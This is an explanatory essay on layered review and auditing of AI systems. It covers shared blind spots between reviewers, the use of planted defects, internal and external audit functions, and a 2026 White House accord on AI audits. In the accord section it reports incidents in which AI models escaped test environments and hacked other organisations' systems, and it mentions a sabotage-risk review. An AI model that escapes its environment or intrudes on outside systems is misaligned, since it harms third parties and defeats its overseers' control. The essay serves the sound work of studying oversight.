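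Reason's 1997 diagram included the workplace conditions behind each weakness, but the simpler diagram he published in 2000 left them out. Anyone who knows only the later diagram could easily assume that the holes are unrelated.

People also interpret the picture differently. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly in healthcare quality and safety, who considered themselves familiar with the model. They answered an average of 15.3 out of 23 questions correctly, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. Most (89%) agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 32% agreed that adding a slice does. The respondents were volunteers, and Perneger decided which answers were correct. He counted the majority's answer about the extra slice as wrong, but their doubts would be justified where layers share a blind spot.

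### What several approvals are worth

Suppose three layers look for the same defects and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 defects, eight reach the public.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 defects are invisible to all three layers. Each layer still misses 200 in total, so its record looks exactly as good as before. But 100 of those misses are the invisible defects, and the other 100 come from the 900 that it could have seen, which is one in nine. The share that gets past everybody is

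0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10.1%. That is 101 defects instead of eight.

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, if 10% of defects are invisible to every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the second layer is well worth having, the third catches ten more defects in 1,000, and the fourth catches one. A much less careful fourth reviewer, who missed half of all defects but did so independently of the other three, would cut the share that gets through from 10.1% to about 5.1%. So a company that can afford one more reviewer should look for someone who notices different things, even if she is less thorough. For the hiring assistant, a careers adviser from a Polish vocational school might add more than a second lawyer.

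The 10% is an assumption. To estimate its own figure, a company has to look at which defects the layers miss together, because each layer's success rate can be the same whether or not the layers share a blind spot.

### How layers come to share a blind spot

Reviewers often start from the same questionnaire. If the engineers describe a hiring assistant as a document sorter, the tester, the lawyer and the ethics reviewer will all look for the faults of a document sorter. An AI summary of the submission can have the same effect, since everyone who relies on it will miss whatever it leaves out. At least one reviewer should use the product before reading anything the team has written about it.

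Reviewers may also answer to the same manager. They may well see the defect, but each may decide separately that it isn't worth annoying him about, which leaves the applicants no better off than if nobody had noticed. Something like this may have happened with Meta's chatbot standards, which several departments approved.

Under a shared deadline, most reviewers keep the checks they can do at their desks and drop those that depend on other people, such as interviewing applicants or waiting for a recruiter in Kraków to read 50 reasons. Four hurried reviewers therefore tend to miss the same defects, those that only an outsider would have pointed out.

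The hardest cause to notice is a shared assumption. If everybody on the project wrote their own CV on a laptop, it may not occur to anyone that some CVs are photographed. Evidence can also depend on a shared assumption. Both the training and the A/B test of the GPT-4o update relied on users' approval as a sign of quality.

Keeping reviewers apart would make their mistakes more independent, but they would lose one another's findings. In the review of version 12, for example, the testers' impression and the ethics reviewer's objection were more persuasive together. As with raters, it's best if reviewers write down their own findings before comparing them.

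### Measuring each layer

The most direct test of a layer is to plant defects and count how many it finds. An auditor might attach the test report for version 9 to version 12, or alter a copy of the assistant so that it ranks people lower for gaps in employment. She keeps a register of the planted defects so that none reaches a customer. If a layer finds 40 of 50 planted defects, it has missed 20% of them, but with only 50 defects its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

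Planted defects can also expose a shared blind spot, as long as several layers ought to catch them. The employment gaps are a good example, because the tester, the lawyer and the ethics reviewer each have grounds to object. Suppose the auditor gives all three 50 such defects, and each of them misses ten. If their misses were independent, an average of 0.4 defects would be missed by all three. If all three miss the same five, that is very unlikely to be chance, and the auditor can look for what those five have in common.

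The method's weakness is that she can't plant a defect she hasn't thought of, and she may well share her colleagues' assumptions. Incidents at other companies and complaints from applicants are better sources than her imagination.

Real incidents don't have this weakness. Each one got past every layer, and tracing it back shows where the review failed. There are four main possibilities:

| What happened before release | Example | What needs repair |
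|---|---|---|
| No layer had the task of looking | Nobody compared the length of reasons in the two languages | The division of work |
| The product never reached the right layer | A ranking tool went through a light check as a document sorter | The routing |
| A layer looked and missed it | The test set contained no photographed CVs | The layer's method |
| A layer found it and somebody overruled the finding | An executive accepted a four-place gap between languages | The way the company decides |

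After 20 incidents, the company knows what to spend its money on. If 12 of them belong in the last row, more reviewers won't help, because the existing reviewers are doing their job but being ignored. An incident that three layers all missed is evidence that they share a blind spot.

An investigation also depends on how the investigator thinks accidents happen. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, which represents an accident as five falling dominoes. Four of the five mainly concern the person who made the mistake. An investigator who follows this model will trace a misread diploma to the tester who signed the report and stop there, while one who looks for latent failures will also ask who gave her two days. The company can also trace only the incidents that somebody noticed, and rejected applicants rarely notice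 when something has gone wrong.

Refusals and required changes are easier to count. The number of refusals alone is a poor measure of a layer's influence, but comparisons can be informative. For instance, a company can count the changes that only one layer required. If, over a year, other reviewers had already asked for every change the lawyer required, her review has added nothing but formal approval. The company can also assign similar submissions to two ethics reviewers at random. If one requires changes in 30% of her cases and the other in 3%, at least one of them is judging badly.

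Counting how often a layer requires changes can also reveal pressure from deadlines. Suppose a layer usually requires changes in 30% of submissions, but in only 8% during the week before a big conference. The products are unlikely to have improved that much in a week. In every comparison, somebody has to check that the required changes are in the released product.

Finally, two reviewers can estimate how many defects both of them have missed. Suppose they examine the same version separately. One finds 40 defects, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found 20 of the second reviewer's 30, or two thirds. If she found two thirds of all the defects, the total is

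40 ÷ (20 ÷ 30) = 60

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Between them, the reviewers have found 50 different defects out of an estimated 60, so about ten remain to be found. With lists this short, the total could plausibly be as high as 70.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' finds are independent, so a shared blind spot makes the estimate too low. Suppose the product has another 20 defects that neither reviewer can see because neither reads Polish. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 60, but the product has 80 defects and 30 remain unfound. Easy defects also lower the estimate, because both reviewers find them and the large overlap looks like thorough work. Dividing the product between reviewers causes the opposite error. If one reads only the Polish applications and the other only the English ones, their lists will barely overlap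 and the estimate will be far too high. If both examined the whole product, it's safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Internal audit at AI developers

The people in each layer want their own numbers to look good, so someone outside that layer should collect them. In the three lines model, internal audit does this.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, published in 2020 by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, was an early proposal for auditing AI. It called for auditors inside the company to follow a product through development, because outsiders usually see it only after release. The audit covered one product at a time and had five stages: setting the scope, mapping the people and teams involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

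Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, ask how a developer of the most advanced models could set up a permanent audit team that reports to the board. They found little evidence that checks at these companies went beyond narrow technical subjects, such as tests of particular abilities and security certificates. They divide what auditors could examine into three levels:

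| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the findings date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether safety tests reflect the model's real behaviour, and whether its filters block harmful output | Fast, as people find new ways around safeguards | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people take the decisions, with the right information | Slowest | Low |

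Governance audits are cheap because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but this also means they can miss a lot. Equifax, an American credit reporting company, had a risk register and written incident policies when hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but it had not fixed vulnerabilities it already knew about. An auditor who read only the policies could have passed the company. The cheapest kind of audit is therefore the most likely to approve a company whose reviews are only a formality, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that it needs to be combined with evidence from the other levels.

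A company can employ its own auditors, outsource all auditing to a firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know how the work is done and can review secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about the technology and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. A company can also change its approach over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

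Audits are harder to schedule for AI than for banking. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Big AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards would be about three models out of date by the time the next one began. Few companies in any industry manage full audits every quarter, because each one takes weeks and takes up the time of people who should be fixing problems. The study proposes keeping annual audits for governance and stable systems, auditing more often after an incident, and adding shorter reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected comes up. Software can monitor some controls continuously, but it is expensive to set up and must itself be audited.

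The material auditors may see matters at least as much. Gomez and colleagues sort it into four kinds: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system documents; interviews and incident records; and technical evidence, such as test results, logs and code. Auditors who get only the first two kinds will read the same documents as the reviewers they are auditing and are likely to have the same blind spots. More access increases the risk of leaks, which a company can limit by giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a sealed environment, or setting a time limit.

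The study draws on professional standards and experience in other industries. It doesn't measure whether audits make AI developers safer, so its recommendations are sensible but still need testing. The hiring assistant's provider could start much smaller. Each quarter, someone outside the product team could plant 12 defects, trace every incident from that quarter to one of the four causes, and report both results directly to the board.

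### Outside auditors

Customers and regulators may not believe a company's own auditors, however good they are. An outside audit can give better grounds for confidence, depending on what the auditor was allowed to see, what she agreed to examine, who pays her and what the company publishes.

Anthropic analyzed the risk that its models might commit sabotage and asked METR, an independent group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review the analysis. Gomez and colleagues report that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and mostly didn't inspect the sensitive evidence itself. A review with this limited access can find faults in the company's reasoning but is much less likely to find that one of the answers was wrong, so readers need to know whether the reviewers inspected the evidence.

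An audit with a narrow scope can mislead customers even when its report is accurate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may take a favourable finding on a few points as an endorsement of the whole system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind, so she knows the problem first-hand but also has a commercial interest. For the hiring assistant, an auditor might test 500 applications in English and report no unfair differences between groups. A customer in Kraków who reads only the conclusion would not know that applications in Polish were untested. Desai wants reports to state who did the work, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

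Independence is difficult because the company usually chooses the auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. She may soften a finding without noticing. Desai proposes that auditors disclose their other business with the company before they begin, explain their methods and have somebody else check the quality of their work. An auditor also shouldn't assess controls that her firm helped to design. If the board appointed her for a fixed term, the managers whose work she criticises couldn't drop her after one bad report.

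Publication matters because a company that can choose among reports will publish the kind one. Suppose the hiring assistant has a serious fault, and any competent auditor has a 40% chance of missing it. A company that commissions one audit and promises to publish it has a 40% chance of a clean report. If it quietly commissions three, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

and the public sees only that one. Companies can prevent this by announcing the auditor, the scope and the publication date before the work starts. Some details, such as a method for breaking the safeguards, have to stay secret, but the auditor rather than the company should write the public summary.

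### The White House accord

Outside audits of the largest American AI developers became an official expectation on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

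Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links it to several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models also went beyond their test environments.

The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

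1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
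3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Independently of the company, this person or firm assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers differ from the four kinds of human work on the hiring assistant, which each address a different question. In the accord, only the controls directly protect the public from a dangerous model. The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether those controls work, and the committee oversees everyone. This helps catch careless work. But if the controls are designed for the wrong danger, the team and the auditor can both truthfully report that the controls operate as intended, and the committee will read two reports that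 miss the same problem. The companies could reduce this risk by also asking the auditor which dangers the controls don't cover.

The committee may be the most valuable part because it hears from the people running the controls as well as from executives. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of directors might have dismissed the warnings too, but it would at least have had the chance to disagree with the executives.

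Nobody can enforce the accord itself. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who called it a set of "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry". Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Rivals are unlikely to police each other, since each would be inviting the same scrutiny in return.

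The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now appears in place of xAI.)

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
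| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the independent board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the last is only an aim. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and the directors may hold their first meeting before they have an outside report. This timing is understandable in a new arrangement, but it means a company could meet every deadline in the table without an outsider having tested any of its controls.

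The description of the auditor's role has also changed. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The controls are supposed to monitor the models, so an auditor who did this would become part of what she is meant to assess, and the company would need someone else to audit her.

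Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors.

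Both critics would profit from strict rules, because established audit firms could meet them most easily. Their objection is still valid, because the third layer calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" without defining any of those words. Their financial interest matters more in choosing a remedy. If the companies accepted only accredited audit firms, they might exclude small research groups that understand the models better than accountants do. Desai herself accepts that audit firms and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither is qualified to assess everything. The two could work together, with technical evaluators attacking the controls and an audit firm checking that the company has reported the results honestly and acted on them. Unless the six signatories agree on a definition first, each will decide for itself by 31 December who counts as qualified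 and independent.
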